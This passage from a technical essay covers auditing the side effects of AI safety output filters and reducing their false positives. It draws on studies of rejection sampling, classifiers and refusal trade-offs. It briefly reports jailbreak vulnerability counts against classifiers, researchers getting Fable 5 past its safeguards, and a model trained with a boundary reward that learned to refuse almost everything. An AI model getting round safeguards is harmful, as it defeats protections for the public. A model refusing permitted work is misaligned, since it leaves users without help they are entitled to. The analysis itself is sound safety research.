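Prompts for which the classifier accepts nothing need a separate list, since they have no accepted average.

Without the third step, the audit would count the filter's intended effect as a side effect. Suppose the three banned continuations in the battle-scene example are all battle scenes. A perfect filter then lowers the share of battle scenes from 20% to 17.5%, even though it rejects only those three.

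Readers can do this step without reading every completion. Redwood's classifiers missed almost no injuries, so readers could find nearly all of them among the rejected completions, which were less than a third of the total. But if readers mistake harmless text in a dialect for banned text, as Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done when labeling tweets for offensiveness, the audit will miss the classifier's false positives on that dialect.

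For the last step, the auditor can divide the permitted risk by the number of features, but this is very strict when several features have really changed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. With 100 features and a limit of 10%, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, and so on. If the twelfth is the last one below its threshold, 1.2%, the auditor reports the first twelve features and should expect about one of them to be a false alarm.

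Including the rejected outputs makes the audit much more sensitive. In the battle-scene example, these scenes make up 71% of the harmless texts the filter rejects and 6% of those it accepts. About 30 harmless outputs are enough to detect a difference that large, whereas counting battle scenes in two separate collections takes 270.

The audit finds correlations, so one cause can produce several findings. If battle scenes are longer than other texts, rejecting them also shortens the average output. The auditor can check whether length itself matters by comparing the lengths of accepted and rejected texts within each subject. A more direct test is to edit a rejected text, for example by shortening it but keeping the battle, and run the classifier on it again.

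### Why pooled outputs need weights

An auditor with only one output per prompt can't calculate a shift within each prompt, and may pool the accepted outputs instead. This pool underrepresents difficult prompts, as the earlier example of a single round of deletion showed.

Ziegler and colleagues had to deal with this when they estimated how many injuries got past their filter. If the classifier also missed more injuries on difficult prompts, a simple count among the accepted completions would have been too low. Weighting each completion by 1/Z(x) corrects for this, and the same correction works for any feature:

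filtered average of f = Σ f(y)/Z(x) ÷ Σ 1/Z(x),

where both sums run over the accepted outputs.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 prompts with one output each. The acceptance rate is 0.75 for 900 easy prompts and 0.1 for 100 difficult ones. Battle scenes make up 5% of the outputs for the easy prompts and 50% for the difficult ones, and on each prompt the filter accepts them at the same rate as other outputs. Users therefore see battle scenes 9.5% of the time with or without the filter. But the pool of accepted outputs holds 675 for easy prompts and only 10 for difficult ones, so battle scenes make up just 5.7% of it. The auditor would report a large side effect that no user experienced. Weighting counts the 675 outputs as 900 and the 10 as 100, which brings the estimate back to 9.5%.

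The correction makes the estimate noisier because ten of the 685 outputs now carry a tenth of the total weight. The weighted sample is about as informative as 455 equally weighted outputs. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their error bars were probably too narrow, because they could easily have missed a few failures with very high weights.

An auditor can use a live system's log to make a fair comparison without statistical weighting, by comparing the first and last draws for each prompt. The first is an ordinary unfiltered output, and the last is the one the user received. To leave out the intended effect of removing harmful outputs, the auditor can instead compare the first harmless draw with the last draw. Comparing all the rejected outputs with all the accepted ones would be misleading, because difficult prompts produce far more than their share of rejections.

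### Counting words and topics

An audit like this finds changes only in the features the auditor thought to score. OpenAI's caption counts had the same limit, because its researchers picked the keywords by hand. Comparing every word takes little more work, but ranking words by a simple ratio of frequencies puts chance differences at the top of the list. For example, a word that occurs in two rejected texts and no accepted ones has an infinite ratio.

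The "fightin' words" method, which Monroe and colleagues published in 2008, reduces this problem. It adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups, in proportion to the word's general frequency, and then compares the odds of the word in the two groups. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by its standard error gives a z-score, which is high only if the difference is large compared with the noise.

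*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this to single words and pairs of words in training documents that a safety-related data filter removed or kept. It compares documents within one dataset at a time, so differences between datasets can't affect the result. Many datasets showed no clear pattern, but some showed patterns with no obvious connection to safety. In a collection of mathematics problems, the filter removed documents containing Python error messages at 1.71 times the average rate. In another collection, it removed calculus problems at about half the average rate.

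These rates cover all the removed and kept documents, so they are not a test on fresh data. An auditor should choose the words using half of the prompts and test them on the other half. All the outputs for one prompt should go in the same half, or a quirk of that prompt could appear in both halves and be mistaken for a general pattern.

A reader still has to interpret a word list, for example by working out that "shield", "charge" and "banner", which may each become slightly rarer, all come from battle scenes. A topic model helps by finding groups of words that tend to occur together and estimating how much of each text belongs to each group. The auditor should fit one model to the accepted and rejected texts together, so that the topics mean the same thing in both, and then compare each topic's average share between the two sets.

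Neither method is likely to detect a change in how stories develop. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined stories' openings and emotional arcs. Both became less varied, even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. Researchers had measured the success of those techniques by vocabulary and embeddings.

### Asking a language model to describe the difference

A language model can read samples from two collections of text and propose differences in plain words, such as "contains more scenes of fighting". Zhong, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), using 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. A version of GPT-3 gave a description similar to the human one 7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned it and had another model check its proposals against more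 texts, the figure rose to 61%, and a larger version of GPT-3 reached 76%.

The successor to this system, D5, also takes a statement of what the user wants to know. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split each collection in half. They prompted GPT-3 with samples from the first halves until it had proposed 60 differences. A smaller model then judged whether each proposed description fitted each text, and the system dropped descriptions that didn't fit one collection clearly more often than the other. People checked some of the remaining descriptions on texts from the second halves, which the system had not used.

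On 300 artificial problems with known answers, the best version, which used GPT-4, found the right difference 27% of the time. That fell to 8% without the check and 15% without the stated goal. Each problem also contained a more obvious difference that was irrelevant to the goal. This makes the test hard but similar to auditing a filter, where "describes injuries" would be the obvious difference if the auditor left the banned texts in.

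Zhong and colleagues also ran D5 on 675 real problems and got 3,296 proposed differences. They paid about $1,500 to have people check 21 of these, and 13 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate. They had picked differences that seemed likely to pass, so the success rate for the full set is probably lower. The automatic scores also overstated the differences. According to the model, complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of a low-cost airline than in reviews of its parent company, but according to people they were only 16 points more common. The model's estimate was too high in all five examples in the main text, so an auditor should have people check such an estimate before using it as the size of a side effect.

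*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared two models' answers to the same prompts, which avoids differences caused by the prompts. GPT-4o proposed traits, such as formality or humour, from small batches of paired answers. Two other models then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, reading every pair in both orders. The system dropped traits on which the judges disagreed too often or the two models being compared hardly differed. It then looked for new traits in the pairs that the remaining traits could not explain.

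The researchers tried this on conversations in which people had voted between answers from Llama-3-70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. On pairs set aside for testing, the traits predicted which model wrote which answer 80% of the time, but the human vote only 61% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time on either task. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics.

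VibeCheck has weaknesses that matter for auditing a filter. Dunlap and colleagues report that the judges are often wrong and that repeated runs can find different traits. When they compared ChatGPT's answers with people's, the system found most of the differences that 200 human readers had noticed, but it missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. They suspect GPT-4o, which proposed the differences, missed this one because it has the same fault. A model might likewise overlook a safety classifier's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

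Comparing outputs can also miss rare features. VibeCheck drops any trait on which the two systems differ by less than five percentage points, so a dialect could fall from 4% of the outputs to zero without appearing in the results. A sample of 20 unfiltered outputs would contain no example of it 44% of the time. Checking the rejected outputs helps here too. If the filter rejects a fifth of all harmless outputs, including everything in this dialect, the dialect makes up a fifth of the rejected outputs, and a sample of 20 of those would lack it only about 1% of the time.

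### Comparing the features of a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. The model can process text from any source, so a single "reader" model with its autoencoder can label the outputs of any system with thousands of concepts at once.

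Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B to read the texts, with an autoencoder that had 61,521 labelled concepts. They calculated the share of texts in each collection that contained each concept and kept the 200 concepts whose shares differed most. A language model wrote better labels for these concepts and summarised them as at most ten proposed differences. Another model then checked every response for each proposed difference.

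They compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4's answers clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. On average, the method found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the answers directly, which cost two to eight times as much. It also found rare patterns more reliably. When the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, the autoencoder recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only in some orderings of the texts.

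Checking each response guards against badly labelled concepts, but not against the many false alarms that come from comparing 61,521 concepts. An auditor should therefore draw new outputs and use them to test only the few differences that the first comparison suggested.

The autoencoder may also lack the concepts that matter most for a safety filter. Its maker, Goodfire, removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Jiang and colleagues give this as a possible reason why about 4,000 of the 65,536 entries had no label. Harmless fight scenes and medical questions may depend on those concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also reports that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, which differed only in their random starting values, shared just 30% of their features, so one autoencoder might find a change that another misses.

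Related methods suit other kinds of filtering. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares large sets of images by combining a sparse autoencoder with an estimate of how much more common each kind of image is in one set than in another. It could help find what an image filter removes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) also uses the probabilities that language models give to each word, and finds kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It could help with a model trained on filtered text, but not with an output filter.

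### Showing people whole sets of outputs

People can also notice changes that no feature list includes, if they see enough outputs at once. A rater could read ten outputs from each system for the same prompt, then say which set covers a wider range of content, how the tone differs and what is missing from either set. No published study seems to have done this for a safety filter.

Omissions are easier to see when raters compare sets of outputs instead of single outputs. Suppose filtering reduces the share of outputs with harmless battle scenes from 17% to 6.25%. A rater who compares one output from each system will find a battle scene only in the unfiltered output 16% of the time, and only in the filtered output 5% of the time. With ten outputs from each system, the figures are 44% and 7%.

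People's judgements of variety can differ widely from their preferences between single outputs. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) compares the system behind DALL·E 2 with the older GLIDE. When people saw one image from each, they judged the newer system more realistic 48.9% of the time, nearly a tie. When they saw a grid of 16 images from each for the same caption, they judged the newer system more diverse 70.5% of the time.

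*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for fiction. Three people rated sets of five stories, written by differently trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two versions scored nearly the same for quality (4.01 and 4.02) but very differently for diversity (2.82 and 3.87). Here the raters judged both quality and diversity from the whole set, so they evidently noticed the lack of variety but didn't lower the quality score for it.

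A third version wrote poor stories, scoring 1.79 for quality. By automatic measures, its diversity was close to that of the best version, but people rated its diversity only 2.95. They may have been reluctant to call bad stories diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) also found that people give low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. This effect should matter less for a filter like Redwood's, whose outputs were nearly as good as the unfiltered ones.

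How accurately people compare the diversity of outputs depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed expert raters pairs of image sets for which the researchers knew the right answer. When asked only which set was more diverse, the raters were right 30% of the time with four images per set, no better than guessing. When the question named the aspect to compare, such as the material of a chair, they were right 82.5% of the time. With eight images per set, naming the aspect brought accuracy to only 53.3%, but asking raters to count the different kinds first raised it to 77.9%.

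Raters comparing sets of ten stories should first count the subjects in each set. But an auditor will only think to count subjects, or any other aspect, if they already suspect that it has changed. Sorting outputs by similarity doesn't require the auditor to name an aspect in advance. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three people sorted the outputs in each set of 20 into groups of similar ones, and the number of groups served as the measure of variety. An automatic measure ranked ten such sets in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.92).

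Raters often disagree when the difference is less obvious. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Asking raters about variety, like computing a diversity score, also doesn't reveal whether feasts have replaced battles. To find that change, raters would have to list the subjects in each set and note which are missing from the other.

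## Can the side effects be reduced while banned content stays out?

A designer can always reject fewer harmless texts by raising the threshold, but this also lets more banned text through. Suppose the designer in the battle-scene example raises it until 10 of the 20 rejected continuations pass: six harmless battle scenes, three other harmless texts and one banned text. Harmless battle scenes recover from 6.25% to 12.2% of the output, but 1.1% of the output is now banned text, up from zero.

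Changing the threshold can't reduce both false positives and false negatives, because the classifier's scores put the outputs in a fixed order and the threshold only determines where to cut it. Reducing both requires a classifier that better separates banned outputs from acceptable ones. Without one, the designer can change what the generator writes, or change what happens after a rejection so that each false positive does less damage.

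### Better classifiers and narrower categories

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the predecessor of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could wrongly flag no more than 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

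Cunningham and colleagues later compared a rebuilt version of that system with three newer designs. People tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five.

| Design | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
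| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

The newer designs refused less and, taken together, had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query, so better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error. The counts are too small to rank the three newer designs.

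The last design starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. A false alarm from the probe alone only adds some computation. The two also tend to make different mistakes, so a harmless exchange that one scores too high often gets a lower score from the other. The system refuses less than 1% of what the probe passes on.

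The drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% between the two published systems overstates the progress. The rebuilt older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and its thresholds were set to flag just 0.1% of WildChat, so much of the drop probably came from different settings. These rates also include correct refusals and are averages over all subjects. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

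Narrowing the banned category can reduce rejections much further. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules defining the category, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic reports that the system then switched to its substitute model about 85% less often for biology questions. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

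Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Its detailed figure is about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities with the model, which the earlier safeguards blocked. Neither percentage measures how many harmful requests the new classifiers miss. Because of their wider safety margin, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 are also still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

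A designer can also adjust the safeguards according to who is asking. Anthropic offers vetted security specialists and life scientists Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. A question about a virus is less likely to be misuse when it comes from a vetted virologist than from an anonymous account, so loosening the threshold for vetted virologists restores useful answers with less risk than loosening it for everyone. Scientists outside the programme don't benefit, and at first Anthropic admitted only organisations in the United States.

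### Training the generator to avoid borderline outputs

A developer could instead train the generator to write fewer texts that the classifier rejects. The obvious method is to penalise rejected outputs, but that teaches the generator to stop just short of the threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards distance from the threshold on either side:

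reward = u + |t − 0.5|.

Here u is a helpfulness score from a reward model, t is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. The second term adds 0.05 for an output with a t of 0.45, and 0.48 for an output with a t of 0.02 or 0.98. Rewarding a clearly unsafe output is acceptable because the filter will catch it.

Ball and Haupt justify the reward with a short proof. They assume that showing an output becomes less valuable as its score rises, that rejecting it becomes more valuable, and that the threshold lies where the two values are equal. The system then does worst on outputs exactly at the threshold. The assumptions fail if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of text, and Ball and Haupt warn that training might then lead the model to produce more of that text.

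They trained four open models on 7,880 prompts, about half of which were attempts to trick the model. GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered replies for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harmfulness (0 to 3). Each cell in the table gives helpfulness first and harmfulness second.

| Model | Before training | Trained on helpfulness score alone | Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
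| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

Boundary Guidance made all four models less harmful, with little change in helpfulness for the three larger ones. But training on the helpfulness score alone did about as well for the Qwen models, so Gemma is the only model that the boundary term clearly helped. Each result comes from a single training run with replies of at most 96 tokens.

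When Ball and Haupt trained with the boundary term alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Refusing is an easy way to get a score near zero, and the boundary term rewards it as much as a good answer. The larger models didn't start refusing almost everything, but the 7B model lost much of its helpfulness (2.99 to 2.10) when a smaller classifier supplied the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a second judge, rated every model except the largest as less helpful after training on the boundary term alone.

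Steering away from the threshold could remove harmless borderline content, because the boundary term treats harmless and harmful texts alike if both score 0.45. In the battle-scene example, suppose the five harmless scenes that pass the filter all score just below the threshold. Training would then push the generator to stop writing those as well as the 12 that the filter rejects, and harmless battle scenes could fall from 6.25% of the output to nothing. The filter would produce fewer false positives, because the generator would no longer write the texts that caused them. An audit of rejected outputs would miss this loss, which would show up only in a comparison with the original generator.

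Ball and Haupt did not measure subjects, dialects or variety, so nobody knows how often this happens. It is unlikely to matter much on ordinary requests, where at least 99% of outputs already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training. But on openly harmful questions, the three larger models trained with the full reward lost 0.18 to 0.33 points of helpfulness. Safe alternatives and safety advice count toward the helpfulness score, so some of the lost content may have been harmless.

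*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training target that might preserve more variety. To keep training from concentrating the model on a few successful answers, the method removes wrong answers and trains the model towards the right ones in their original proportions, with a setting that trades precision against diversity. On formal mathematical proofs, it beat all earlier methods on coverage, the diversity side of that trade-off. With a safety classifier in place of the proof checker, the same target would protect variety among the accepted texts, but acceptable text that the classifier wrongly flagged would still count as a wrong answer.

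### Restoring a chosen feature

Once an audit has shown which harmless features have become rarer, the designer can give more weight to the remaining examples that have them, as OpenAI did with the training images for DALL·E 2. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) showed how to do this for a language model's outputs in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Their method can require every output to meet one condition, such as passing a classifier, and a set share of outputs to have some feature.

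Let q be the filtered distribution and f the feature. Of all the distributions that give f the desired average, the one with the smallest KL divergence from q has the form

r(y) = q(y) × e^(λf(y)) / C,

where C makes the probabilities sum to 1. To find λ, one draws a large sample, weights each output by e^(λf(y)), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of f reaches the target.

In the battle-scene example, the filter accepts five harmless battle scenes and 75 other texts. A perfect filter would have left battle scenes at 17.5% of the output. To restore that share, each of the five needs a weight of 3.19, which raises its probability from 1.25% to 3.5%. The system can apply the weights by keeping every accepted battle scene and randomly discarding 69% of the other accepted texts. Each output then takes an average of 3.5 draws instead of 1.25.

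The restored output matches the original generator in its share of battle scenes, but its KL divergence from the generator rises from 0.22 to 0.30. Five scenes now fill the share that 17 used to, so readers see the same ones more often. If the 12 rejected scenes were all sea battles, sea battles are still missing. Any banned text that the classifier mistakes for an ordinary battle scene also becomes 2.8 times as common, which undoes part of the filter's protection on the subject where mistakes are most likely.

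As with DALL·E 2's images, reweighting cannot restore a subject that the filter has removed completely, because zero times any weight is still zero. Reweighting also causes problems when only a few examples of a subject remain. If the filter accepted one harmless battle scene and 79 other texts, that scene would need a weight of 16.8, and 17.5% of users would receive the same text.

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, show that a sampler that discards draws to reach a target distribution can normally come as close as the designer likes by discarding more of them. But if the draws never include some part of the target, a gap as large as that part remains. If a filter rejects all the battle scenes, the total variation distance between its output and the harmless part of the original output stays at 17.5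 points, however many texts the system draws. The only remedy is to change the classifier so that it accepts some battle scenes.

The experiments behind these methods used versions of GPT-2 and did not involve a safety filter. Khalifa and colleagues trained a generator of short biographies towards a target of 50% women. The share rose from 7.4% to only about 36%, because training only approximated the target distribution. Eikema and colleagues started with a similar model, trained to write about equal numbers of male and female scientists, and discarded some of its outputs to correct the remaining error. The share of women reached 44.8% when they kept one output in ten and 49.5% when they kept one in a thousand. Exact proportions can therefore take a great deal of computation, though most of the improvement took relatively little.

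### Refusing or switching models

A system that refuses after a rejection, instead of drawing again, does not move probability to other subjects. In the battle-scene example, it returns each of the 80 accepted continuations 1% of the time, as before, and refuses the other 20% of the time. The filter still blocks 12 of the 17 harmless battle scenes, but users can see that something is missing. They may complain to the operator, which they would not do if the system silently replaced the scene. The drawback is that one user in five gets no story.

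Passing flagged requests to another model reduces that side effect. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal". This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but the system sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. By August, it was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead.

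The user's loss depends on the gap between the two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the pass rate on the agent benchmark Agents' Last Exam was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the system diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point difference is only a rough measure of the loss. On cybersecurity tasks, where the classifiers fire most reliably, Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, so a security specialist would have gained little by using the newer model for them.

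Making an intervention visible can also increase false positives. Fable 5 launched with further safeguards that worked, without telling the user, against requests to help develop frontier language models. After protests, Anthropic concluded that it had chosen wrongly and made the safeguards visible within days. According to the company's explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and "very few false positives". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

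Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises the hidden safeguards much more than the visible ones, which it describes as frustrating but consistent. Rejection sampling also hides its interventions, so the same objection applies. When the user asks for a story, they may prefer a silent replacement, since many continuations would do. For a medical question, a visible refusal is usually safer than a fluent answer that omits what the classifier flagged, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

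### When the side effects are worth accepting

Some banned outputs are dangerous enough to justify many false positives. Let M be the cost of showing a banned output, F the cost of rejecting a harmless one, and p the probability that an output is banned. Rejection is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so the best threshold is

F / (F + M).

If missing a harmful text is a thousand times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the threshold should be about 0.1%, so the filter should reject even a text that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Redwood Research's thresholds of around 0.2% would suit a ratio of about 500 to one if its classifier's scores had been accurate probabilities. Few people would set the ratio that high for an injury in a story, but many would for help with a biological weapon.

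Anthropic defends a wide margin in Fable 5's biology safeguards. Its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful requests can look like ordinary research, such as the work on toxic components of snake venom that led to the blood pressure drug captopril. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. A wide margin also gives some protection against attacks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

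The argument depends on how much a banned output adds to what people can already get elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming and debugging more often. By Anthropic's account, programmers were therefore inconvenienced to prevent something that other models already made possible, although the new classifier may also stop more serious attacks that use the same technique.

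The formula also counts each false positive separately, as if it did the same harm whatever else the filter rejects. But losing a battle scene matters more when the filter rejects all of them than when it rejects one in ten, because the reader can't find another. F should therefore be higher for a kind of text that the filter has nearly eliminated, and so should the threshold, unless the danger is great enough to justify losing the whole subject.
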